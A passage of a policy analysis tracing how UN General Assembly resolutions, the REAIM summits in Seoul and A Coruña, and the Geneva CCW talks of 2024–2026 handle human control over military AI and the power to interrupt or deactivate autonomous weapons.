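The body of A/79/88 has two parts, which differ greatly in standing. In the first and longer part, the UN summarises what states wrote, "without prejudice to their individual positions". In the second, six paragraphs long, Guterres gives his own conclusions.

The summary mentions stopping a system several times. Paragraph 13 lists six things humans must retain to have control, the last of which is "the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system". Paragraph 85 includes continuous monitoring by an operator among measures to reduce risk, "ensuring the possibility of termination", a phrase close to Russia's wording. Paragraph 26 mentions self-destruction and self-deactivation.

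Paragraph 13 is the best evidence in any UN document of this period that human control presupposes a means of stopping. But it is weaker than it looks, because it attributes the list to "States" without saying how many, and Austria, France and the Netherlands had each described human control without the sixth item. Merging dozens of submissions also blurred some of them. Paragraph 81, for example, presents self-destruction as a way of ensuring human approval for changes to a mission, which makes little sense. Japan had proposed it to limit where and for how long a weapon operates.

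In his own conclusions, Guterres found "widespread recognition that human control is essential" and called on governments to "act urgently to preserve human control over the use of force", but he did not mention interruption or deactivation. He repeated his demand for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and would regulate all others. He called the autonomous targeting of people a moral line that nobody must cross.

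He may have thought that the details belonged in the treaty. But the submissions had already given him a list, and leaving it in the summary made it easy to quote the report in favour of human control without taking a position on off switches. Stop Killer Robots did much the same when it welcomed the report, emphasising the call to preserve human control. The campaign added that the report raised concerns that the Geneva talks had not reflected, partly because not every state takes part in them.

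### Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

The Assembly adopted its second resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, whose title uses the draft's number.

More members voted in favour in 2024 than in 2023 because more took part. The share in favour was 91 percent of the 167 members that voted or abstained in 2023, and 90 percent of 184 in 2024. India went from voting against to abstaining, and North Korea from abstaining to voting against. China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained both times.

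Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine voted for the first resolution but abstained on the second. All six are in or near the war in Ukraine, where drones that can work through jamming are valuable, so they may have become warier of new limits. Their motives cannot be inferred from their votes alone, however, since Fiji also abstained on the second resolution just over six months after it asked for immediate treaty negotiations in the Assembly.

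In resolution 79/62, the Assembly set up consultations on autonomous weapons, to be held in New York in 2025. Several governments had wanted much more. Malawi had proposed that the Assembly consider starting treaty negotiations in 2024, and Fiji thought the Assembly was the ideal place for them. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2024), urged governments to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the 2026 deadline. The Assembly instead took up a more modest suggestion from Guterres, who had said alongside his call for a treaty that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters in his report.

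The submissions had gone much further on stop provisions than the Assembly did. Pakistan had proposed a treaty clause on interrupting and deactivating weapons, which became one of six elements of human control in the UN's summary. Guterres kept human control but left out the elements, and the Assembly then arranged talks between governments. Its decision included no stop provision, but the talks gave Pakistan, Mexico and the Philippines another place to argue for one, in front of countries outside the CCW.

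After the New York consultations, the Assembly's next resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57 of December 2025, did not address stopping them. Governments that wanted wording on deactivation still had to pursue it in the rolling text in Geneva.

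## The Seoul Blueprint and the first Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024

At the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed the Blueprint for Action. On 24 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which UNODA describes as the Assembly's first on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on both texts, and within five weeks a phrase from the Blueprint about human judgement and control appeared in the draft resolution. Neither text contains a stop provision, but the Blueprint comes closer to the subject than the Call to Action did.

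### The summit and the states that stayed out

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit on 9 and 10 September, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It followed workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online event for Europe and North America. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025), Manoj Harjani values these meetings mainly because they gave smaller and poorer countries a say.

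South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), reported that representatives of over 90 states met on the second day and that 61 states supported the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* says 96 countries attended and 30 did not endorse it. The figure of 30 is probably rounded, since 61 and 30 add up to 91, not 96. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

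The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine were among the countries that endorsed the Blueprint. Pakistan and the Philippines also endorsed it, five weeks after the UN had published proposals from both countries that people should be able to interrupt and deactivate autonomous weapons. They had not necessarily changed their minds, because their proposals concerned autonomous weapons while the Blueprint covers all military AI, and a government can endorse a modest text and still want a stricter one elsewhere.

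China had endorsed the Call to Action and sent a delegation to Seoul, but did not endorse the Blueprint. In Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Chinese officials described their principles but did not explain this decision. The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, had called for risk assessment, training and "necessary protection measures", all of which are compatible with the Blueprint.

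China probably did not decline to endorse the Blueprint because of its wording on human control, since China voted on 6 November to keep nearly the same wording in the Assembly's draft. The paragraph on nuclear weapons was probably not the reason either. RSIS notes that later that year the leaders of China and the United States agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

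Two other parts of the Blueprint may have been harder for China to accept. The states call in paragraph 6 for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", and China regularly criticises export controls. Its delegate did so at the First Committee meeting of 6 November, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The states also acknowledge the US-led Political Declaration in paragraph 19. Resolution 79/239, which China supported, has no equivalent of either passage. The evidence is only circumstantial, but objections to these passages would fit China's votes better than a dislike of human control does.

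### Human judgement and control in paragraph 9(e)

The REAIM (2024) text has a short opening and 20 numbered paragraphs. As in the A Coruña document, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", including themselves, to affirm, recognise, stress or acknowledge everything that follows. In paragraph 4, the states single out AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as deserving particular attention, so the text covers both the twelve drones and the targeting software at headquarters.

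None of the paragraphs mentions stopping a system. The nearest word is "deletion" in paragraph 17, which concerns data. In the opening, the states say armed forces should apply AI responsibly throughout its "entire life cycle", but do not list the stages.

Most of the Blueprint's wording on the role of humans is in paragraph 9, a list of six principles that the states call "not exhaustive". A government could therefore add a recall command to its own principles without contradicting the list. Under 9(c), responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". This is firmer than the Call to Action's promise to work towards keeping humans responsible. Both passages concern who is responsible for an attack, and neither addresses whether anyone can stop it.

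Under 9(e) of the Blueprint, "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained" when armed forces develop, deploy and use AI. This includes "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". In the earlier Call to Action, governments had asked only for human oversight, with a caveat about people's limited time and capacities. The Blueprint has no such caveat, and "control" is a stronger word than "oversight", since an officer who watches drones on a screen but cannot intervene has some oversight of them but arguably no control.

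However, the words around "control" weaken it. Read literally, 9(e) requires only appropriate measures that *relate* to control over the use of force, so a government need not give anyone that control. A course that teaches officers to judge targets would qualify, as would a rule that an officer must choose the road before launch, or a recall command. Of the three, only the recall command would help after the drones have begun to hit milk tankers.

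South Korea's own position shows how loosely "appropriate" can be interpreted. A month before the summit, the UN published a submission in which South Korea had written that the laws of war do not necessarily require human involvement. South Korea could host the summit and endorse 9(e) without giving up this view, since it could argue that very little human involvement is appropriate in some attacks.

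The phrase "over the use of force" also narrows the second half of 9(e). Software that proposes a stretch of road or sorts intercepted messages does not itself use force. For such systems, the governments ask for appropriate human involvement but do not mention control. The officer's power to reject the software's proposal would probably satisfy that request, even if nobody at headquarters could switch the software off after a run of bad proposals.

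### Safeguards and monitoring

To make AI reliable and trustworthy, the states want "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences", including those from biased data or algorithms (paragraph 9(d)).

Paragraph J of the Political Declaration, from ten months earlier, begins much like 9(d) but goes on to mention disengaging or deactivating a system, which 9(d) does not. The United States and South Korea had endorsed both texts, and the Blueprint's drafters knew of the declaration because they listed it in paragraph 19. They could therefore have used wording on deactivation that dozens of governments, including one of the summit's organisers, had already accepted.

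9(d) covers prevention best. The drones' manufacturer could make the mistake rarer by adding thousands of pictures of milk tankers to the recognition software's training data. That would be a sensible safeguard and would plainly fit 9(d), but it would not protect the drivers when the software still got it wrong. The words "unintended consequences" could also cover a recall command, because a drone that breaks off after its first mistake causes fewer of them. A government could therefore cite 9(d) to justify buying a recall command, but it could also comply without one.

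The phrase "continuous monitoring processes" in paragraph 10 comes closest to describing watching a system in use. It is one of nine kinds of measure in the paragraph, along with testing, training, exercises, cyber security and national oversight mechanisms. The governments invite stakeholders to commit to "further discussions" and to dialogue on developing such measures, but they do not promise to monitor anything.

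They also specify no action to take when monitoring reveals a fault, and the phrase is broad enough to cover very different practices. An operator might follow the drones' video live and see the first tanker burn. An engineer might compare error rates each month and send the manufacturer a report, so that the next version can tell milk from fuel. Both are monitoring continuously, but only the operator could have used an abort button.

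The Seoul text includes monitoring, in paragraph 10, but not the power to stop a weapon, which Mexico had earlier joined to constant monitoring. Monitoring does presuppose that somebody can respond to what it reveals, but that response could be the engineer's report rather than a halt.

### Nuclear decisions in paragraph 5

The strictest wording on the human role concerns nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5, the states stress the need for "human control and involvement" in every step essential to informing or carrying out a decision to use these weapons. Unlike in 9(e), they do not qualify this with "appropriate", and they call for control itself rather than measures that relate to it.

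The same phrase appeared in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration. The November version omitted it because, according to Depp, many signatories feared that it would legitimise nuclear weapons. The Blueprint seems to avoid this objection by adding that the sentence is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

Human control over nuclear decisions is mainly the power to approve them. If a person must carry out every critical step, that person can prevent a launch by doing nothing, so a separate means of stopping the machine matters less than it does for drones that choose their own targets. It still matters for software "informing" those decisions. If early-warning software reports missiles that do not exist, for instance, the officers on duty need to take it out of use quickly. Paragraph 5 covers such software, but the states do not say what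 control over it involves. The Assembly took up AI in nuclear command separately a year later, in resolution 80/23.

### A step forward, or the lowest common denominator

RSIS's Harjani judged the Blueprint an important advance on the Call to Action, which had mostly encouraged further dialogue. He highlighted its points on nuclear weapons, legal reviews of new weapons and the handling of data. He criticized it for giving no guidance on implementation and having no institution behind it. He suggested working groups, each led by one of the five host governments, and warned that the text would achieve little unless countries put money and staff into it.

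In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Brianna Rosen called the principles the "lowest common denominator" of what the participants considered responsible, and was disappointed that about 30 governments still declined to endorse them. She reported wide agreement at the summit that debates on military AI had been too general and abstract. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told her panel that in talks about norms it is easy to reach "low-hanging fruit", such as noting concern, but hard to get much further.

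The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were now "getting more towards action", but later posted that "there are no principles and agreements yet", as DW reported. He presumably meant binding ones, since paragraph 9 lists principles.

Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research defended the slow pace, calling the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and saying that going too fast would put many countries off. This is a reasonable worry about any clause that obliges armies to buy equipment. But the Blueprint's general wording did not win universal support either. China and some 30 other countries did not endorse it, even though it would have committed them to very little.

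On halting a system, both assessments are right about different parts of the text. The text improves on the Call to Action by mentioning control over force and dropping the caveat about human limitations. Rosen's criticism fits paragraphs 9(d) and 10 well, because in each the governments name a problem without offering a remedy. She also argued, from the experience of drone warfare, that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better in practice than law. An army could specify in its rules of engagement who must order drones to break off, and when, but such a rule is useful only if the manufacturer has built drones that can receive the order.

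### From Seoul to New York

On 15 October 2024, five weeks after the summit closed, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee. The UN General Assembly's record lists 22 original sponsors, including all five governments that hosted the summit, as well as the United States, France, Germany and Brazil. Another 43 states joined later.

In the ninth preambular paragraph of the draft, the UN General Assembly is mindful that states need "appropriate safeguards", and it counts among these "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". Apart from the American spelling and one missing "appropriate", the wording on these measures matches 9(e). The same two governments led both efforts, so copying is by far the most likely explanation. RSIS also describes the resolution as incorporating key ideas from REAIM, though the resolution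 does not mention the summits. The clause did not change between October and the final vote.

The drafters did rearrange the material around the phrase:

| | Blueprint for Action | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control over force | Part of "appropriate human involvement" | Part of "appropriate safeguards" |
| Who should act | All stakeholders | States |
| Leading verb | "Acknowledge" | "Mindful" |
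| Malfunctions | Safeguards should reduce the risk | No mention |
| Monitoring | A subject for further discussion | No mention |
| Nuclear decisions | Human control and involvement | No mention |

In effect, the sponsors merged 9(d) and 9(e), taking "appropriate safeguards" from the first and the measures on judgement and control from the second. The merged clause is better in one respect, because it requires states to implement the safeguards, whereas 9(e) does not specify who must maintain human involvement. But the merger removed the reference to malfunctions, which are the most obvious reason to stop a system. It also removed the principle that human involvement extends to all uses of military AI.

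The wording on responsibility also became looser. The sponsors left out the Blueprint's sentence that machines can never take on accountability, and instead defined responsible application to include "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence". In that phrase, "accountable" describes the AI. The sponsors surely meant the people who use it, which the Blueprint had expressed more clearly.

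### How governments voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it both times. According to the UN General Assembly's roll call, Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, while China, India, Israel and the United States voted in favour.

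About 96 percent of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolution, compared with 90 percent for the resolution on autonomous weapons three weeks earlier. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the earlier resolution but sponsored this one. They were willing to endorse a phrase about human judgement and control, whatever their concerns about the consultations on autonomous weapons.

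The Assembly also voted on the clause itself. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records that Russia, Iran and Israel had asked for votes on the draft and on individual paragraphs. The First Committee kept the clause by 146 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, and the Assembly by 143 to 2, with 6 abstentions. The phrase therefore has unusually strong backing for preambular wording, because states considered it separately from the rest of the text and kept it.

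However, the opponents did not single it out. The paragraph defining responsible application had almost the same result in committee, 146 to 2 with 8 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly's report lists Russia and Iran as the two votes against. Russia later told the UN that "responsible" use was a Western concept with controversial criteria, and that the summits devoted to it were "of destructive character". Russia objected to the concept and the forum, since the same submission lists deactivation among Russia's own methods of control.

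Some of the other reservations were unrelated to control. India (2024) voted for the resolution but abstained on the two paragraphs affirming that international law applies, because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict.

Israel voted for the resolution, although it had told the UN that no rule of international law refers to human control over weapons. It could do so because the clause ties the safeguards to states' "respective obligations under applicable international law". A government that thinks it has no obligation to keep weapons under human control can read the clause as requiring nothing new.

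### What the resolution sets in motion

The nine operative paragraphs do not mention human judgement or control. In the first, the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Most of the rest are about discussion. The Assembly encourages states to address opportunities and challenges, to continue assessing the effects on peace and security, and to hold exchanges on responsible application. It also encourages UN offices to spread knowledge. The strongest verb it uses for states is "calls upon", in a request that they share knowledge with developing countries "on a voluntary basis".

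A defence ministry could therefore follow every operative paragraph without considering whether its officers can call back a drone. Only the phrase "responsible application", which appears in both, connects these paragraphs to the preambular clause. A government attending one of the exchanges could argue that responsible application includes the safeguards in the preamble, and that a recall command is one of them, but this would be its own proposal, which the other governments could ignore.

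The list of life-cycle stages includes "decommissioning", but it does not fill this gap either, since it gives nobody the power to interrupt a drone. Stopping one in the middle of an attack would belong under "use" or "operation", which are separate entries. Combined with the first operative paragraph, the list means that the law still applies when an army retires its drones, for instance if it sells them or strips them for parts.

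The most consequential paragraph was probably the seventh, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI and report on them in 2025, with a catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals". Governments that wanted a stop provision could use this process to propose one. But the Assembly asked for a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", so as not to duplicate the work in Geneva. The preamble's wording on human control "over the use of force" suits the twelve drones, but these were now mainly a matter for the Geneva talks. The new process was to concentrate on systems such as the targeting software, and the resolution contains no wording on human control of those systems.

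## The A Coruña summit and the Assembly's work in 2026

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI but does not recommend that anyone be able to halt a system. It also omits the phrase about human control over the use of force that had appeared in the Seoul Blueprint and in resolution 79/239. In June, governments met in Geneva for the first UN talks on military AI as a whole, and in October the First Committee voted again on autonomous weapons.

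### Fewer endorsers

Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document on the closing day. The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the Spanish Foreign Ministry later listed 45. That is still well below the 58 states for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint given in *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, the Global Commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit. Those two figures are slightly higher than the first official counts, presumably because some states joined late.

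Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways. RSIS points out that every earlier REAIM document had the support of at least one of them.

Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned, and that states had lost some momentum by then. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. Her reason bears more directly on halting, because a rule that officers must be able to recall a drone would have been more concrete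 than anything in the document.

The American refusal is poor evidence of the country's position on off switches for military AI. In December 2025 the United States had already voted against General Assembly resolution 80/58 on the subject, after supporting its predecessor a year earlier. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The delegation was objecting to international rule-making, and the Pentagon's own directive requires procedures for deactivating autonomous weapons.

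Of the 45 endorsers, 28 are European, not counting Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye. The endorsers include all five governments that hosted the Seoul summit. They also include Pakistan, the Philippines, Luxembourg, Ireland and Italy, which had each told the UN in 2024 that autonomous weapons should allow for deactivation or something close to it, and Germany and Japan, which had proposed that the weapons deactivate themselves. Wording on halting would therefore have had some likely supporters, although these governments may have preferred to keep the subject for the talks on autonomous weapons. Mexico and Costa Rica, two of the firmest advocates of deactivation in 2024, are not among the endorsers.

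### Loss of control as a risk

In the seventh of the 28 numbered paragraphs in REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the states declare that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles from The Hague and Seoul. The rest of the document consists of recommendations, which made it the most obvious place in the REAIM series to specify what an operator must be able to do.

None of the paragraphs mentions stopping anything. The word "control" appears twice, once in "loss of control" and once in "chains of command and control", which refers to who gives orders to whom.

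Paragraph 1 lists "loss of control" alongside miscalculation, bias and escalation. The states want "enhanced shared understandings" of these risks, but they do not define loss of control or recommend any means of regaining control. A specialist in AI safety might take the phrase to mean that people can no longer correct or shut down a system, while a drone operator might think of a broken radio link. On either reading, the phrase implies that people had some ability to direct the system, but not that this ability must include halting it.

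The states go further in paragraph 11, which covers AI assurance (gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure). They warn that advances in AI "may outpace assurance methods", and mention artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). If testers cannot keep up, armies will discover more faults during operations, when only someone able to halt the system could limit the damage. The states instead recommend anticipating the advances and improving assurance.

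### Before launch and after the attack

Most of the recommendations that would affect the twelve drones apply either before launch or after the attack. Before launch, the army should train its operators, assess the risks, carry out legal reviews and test the drones (paragraphs 13 to 16). Some of these steps could work better than a recall command. Under paragraph 15, testers should link each system to "defined use cases" for which they have validated it. If the manufacturer had validated the drones only against military convoys on closed roads, a careful army would not have sent them to a road that milk tankers use, so it would not have needed to recall them.

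After the attack, the army should have audit trails and a way to report incidents (paragraph 18), and it should consider digital forensics and after-action investigations (paragraph 20). Investigators could then find out which images fooled the drones and who approved the road, which might make the next version safer but would not help the tanker drivers.

The document has much less detail on the period between the launch of an attack and its investigation. Paragraph 9 includes monitoring and decommissioning among the stages through which states should apply responsible principles, and in paragraph 14 the states recommend updating risk assessments as systems and battlefields change. An update could lead an army to withdraw a faulty model of drone from service, perhaps after several bad attacks, but it is too slow to interrupt an attack in progress.

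Paragraph 23(d) would help while something is going wrong, but only at the level of governments. In it, the states suggest "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. If the drones drifted across a border, the army's government could telephone its neighbour and explain that this was a malfunction, not an attack. The neighbour would be more likely to believe this if the caller could add that the drones had been ordered home, but a hotline does not give anyone the means to order them home.

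Two other paragraphs could cover a halt command but don't require one. In paragraph 19 the states recommend procedures that ensure accountability, including through rules of engagement and the design of systems and interfaces. In paragraph 27 they want industry to tackle problems of "human-machine interaction and user interfaces". An abort button is part of an interface, and the order to press it could be part of the rules of engagement. A defence ministry that already wanted both could cite these paragraphs. But a manufacturer could also satisfy paragraph 27 without adding an abort button, for example by making a map display clearer.

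### Human involvement that depends on the system

In paragraph 12, which contains the main wording on the human role, the states emphasise that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This fills a gap in resolution 79/239, which has no wording on human control of such software. If the software at headquarters proposes a stretch of road, an officer has to judge the proposal and can reject it. The states do not address the separate power to switch the software off for every unit that uses it.

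They then say that the "nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate" and list what to consider: the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the training and fatigue of the people involved, and the risks and benefits. This is more useful than the Blueprint's "appropriate", which comes without such a list. An armed drone near a busy road carries more risk than software that schedules repairs, so the list supports supervising the drone more closely.

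Governments can also use the list to justify less supervision. A drone's technical characteristics include whether it has a radio link. If the manufacturer left the link out to save money, the army could argue that little human involvement was appropriate for this kind of drone, even though the army chose to buy it. Similarly, fatigue is a reason to put a second operator on the shift, but a government could treat it as a reason to rely less on operators, much like the Call to Action's caveat about limited time and capacities.

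The changes from the Blueprint are mixed:

| | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the use of force | "measures that relate to human judgement and control" | No mention |
| Decision-support systems | Covered by "appropriate human involvement" | Should support human judgement and not replace it |
| What makes involvement appropriate | Not specified | A list of factors, including context and fatigue |
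| Malfunctions | "Appropriate safeguards" to reduce the risk | Risk assessment, testing and incident reporting |
| Nuclear decisions | "Human control and involvement" | No mention |

The states say they are building on the Blueprint and want to put its principles into practice, so dropping the phrase on control is not a repudiation. But the omission is odd in a text meant to apply those principles, and a government looking for practical advice on control over force will not find any under that name.

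Paragraph 10 comes closest to implying that people can intervene. Under it, states and individuals should remain accountable for their decisions, "including both actions and omissions". If an officer sees the first tanker burn, has a recall command and does nothing, the officer should answer for that omission. Without a recall command, the officer's failure to stop the drones is hardly a decision. The omission was then made by whoever ordered or approved drones that nobody could recall, and that person could also be accountable because paragraph 10 covers the whole life cycle. This is a stronger basis for arguing about off switches than the earlier REAIM wording on responsibility, but somebody still has to make the argument, and can do so only after the harm has occurred.

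### The Global Commission's advice

The summit could draw on expert advice from GC REAIM, which published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commission has a chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The defence ministries of several countries, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, commented on its work before publication.

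The commission's executive summary sets out three guiding principles and five core recommendations, none of which mentions deactivation. Under the second principle, engineers should build AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This is stronger than the REAIM wording because it makes responsibility a design requirement, but an operator can be responsible for a decision without being able to reverse it. In the third core recommendation, the commission also calls on states to "identify key intervention points" between the first idea for a system and its retirement. In context, these are points at which governments can use policy and incentives to influence developers, not moments at which an operator can interrupt an attack.

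The emphasis on design follows partly from the commission's account of how people use decision-support systems. Commanders who regard software as highly reliable may accept a proposed target without checking whether an attack would be lawful. They may also stick to the software's first estimate of casualties after new information has contradicted it, and after long use they may lose the skill to make such estimates themselves. The commission concludes that designers as well as users must address these biases, because people are often unaware of them.

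That is a good reason not to rely on an off switch alone, since an officer who trusts the targeting software too much will not think of suspending it. But responsibility by design also supports having the switch, because engineers have to build a recall command and a safe response to it before the drones leave the factory.

The commission follows its core recommendations with more detailed guidance for each stage of a system's life and for states and industry. The governments at A Coruña only took note of the report and its recommendations. In paragraph 4 of their document, they singled out responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and "robust oversight and accountability mechanisms". They did not include any recommendation on deactivation in the document.

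RSIS finds that they took up all three guiding principles but only two of the five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies for human responsibility. They left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a legally binding agreement that people must keep control of the decision to authorise nuclear weapons.

According to RSIS, the last omission was to be expected because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they deploy them. This explains why the Pathways contain no call for a binding agreement. It explains less well why they do not mention nuclear weapons at all, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States had accepted non-binding wording on human control of nuclear decisions in Seoul. France and the United Kingdom had voted against the Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command two months before the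 summit, and may not have wanted to reopen the argument.

In the last paragraph of the Pathways, the states call on future hosts to work with industry to turn the principles into practical guidance. A later summit could therefore still define what an operator must be able to do, but A Coruña ended with no indication of whether another would be held. RSIS recommends that a fourth summit focus on concrete ways to implement limits instead of producing another outcome document. This might work well for a recall command, because engineers and officers could agree on what a drone should do when told to break off, even if they had not settled what "human control" means.

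### Three days in Geneva

Governments had another chance to raise the question of halting military AI at the June exchanges. UNODA records that resolution 80/58 opened the exchanges to all UN members and to the ICRC, academics, companies and civil society. Governments were to discuss the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, proposals for new norms and possible next steps.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) described the meeting, held from 15 to 17 June, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, so the meeting lacked a government with recent wartime experience of the software under discussion. American forces had used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026.

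Software of this kind poses a different problem from the drones. If it begins to propose bad targets, somebody has to decide whether to suspend it for one unit or for the whole army, and how the staff will work without it. Many participants in Geneva worried that AI speeds up combat decisions, leaves less time for informed human judgement, and increases the scope for errors and malfunctions. These worries support a power to suspend the software, but staff who have no time to check individual targets may not notice when to use it.

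The measures Klare lists do not include such a power. Some participants discussed a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Others considered exchanges of information or a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. Under a ban, armies would not use AI targeting software, so they would not need to be able to suspend it. Exchanges of information would leave them free to use it without that ability. Requiring armies to be able to suspend the software would fall between these options and might suit governments that want to keep using AI but fear its mistakes.

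Klare reports no government proposing this, but that is only weak evidence that none did, because a short article cannot cover everything delegates said in three days. The delegates did not reach consensus on any measure, and Russia's representative firmly opposed all binding ones. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

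Resolution 80/58 also requires UNODA to submit "a written factual summary" of the exchanges to the First Committee at the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Including a proposal on deactivation in the summary would put it in front of governments that had stayed away, such as the United States, but would not make it UN policy. The UN's 2024 summary of states' views on autonomous weapons included the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, but the Assembly's next resolution on the subject left it out.

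### The First Committee vote of October 2026

In October the First Committee supported a new resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A year earlier, the committee had approved the corresponding draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. The increase of seven does not necessarily mean that any government changed its mind, because the number of states taking part varies. In 2025, 169 states voted or abstained in the committee and 177 in the full Assembly, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

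The full Assembly votes later, as it did on 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025. The October result shows that support for the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons held up, but it does not mean that the Assembly has adopted the new text.

It also cannot show whether the wording on the role of humans has changed. Resolution 80/57 of 2025 mentioned the role of humans in the use of force only in its preamble. Moving that phrase into an operative paragraph would make it more prominent, but would still not help an officer stop drones that had begun to hit civilian vehicles. A reference to interrupting or deactivating a weapon would be a real change, even in the preamble, because none of the Assembly's three earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons contains one.

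The Assembly's wording on AI in nuclear command, in resolution 80/23 of December 2025, is much firmer. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the operative paragraphs of that year's draft, and the first begins with "Demands", as the UN's press summary had suggested. Under the draft, states must maintain "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those with AI, until the weapons have been eliminated.

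The demand covers control over the systems themselves, not only over the decision to launch. Officers who cannot take faulty early-warning software offline have little control over it, so the wording comes close to assuming that they have a way to stop it. A government could still argue that its officers control the system because they are free to ignore its warnings. The United Nations recorded nine votes against the resolution, six of them from nuclear-armed states. The Assembly's firmest language on human control therefore has some of its weakest support among the states that would have to apply it.

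The October vote came before the CCW's parties had decided what to do with the Geneva experts' text on autonomous weapons. The experts had agreed on it in September, AFP reported, and the parties met in November, when the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

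## Deactivation in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2024–2026

The General Assembly's resolutions up to 80/57 left the details of any rules on autonomous weapons to the CCW talks in Geneva. Diplomats there were still negotiating over deactivation in the last week of a three-year mandate. The Dutch chair's rolling text included a deactivation measure by December 2025, and so did the draft report when the final session opened on 31 August 2026. It is less certain that the report the experts adopted on 4 September includes it. They kept a requirement for control and human judgement, with a list of measures to put it into practice, but dropped several other safeguards in the final days.

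### The clause in the chair's drafts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed the first rolling text at its second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, and UNODA lists two more, dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in den Bosch explained the December changes to observers at an online meeting in January. On 7 July he circulated a draft final report that incorporated the June text. He described these steps at the opening of the last session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

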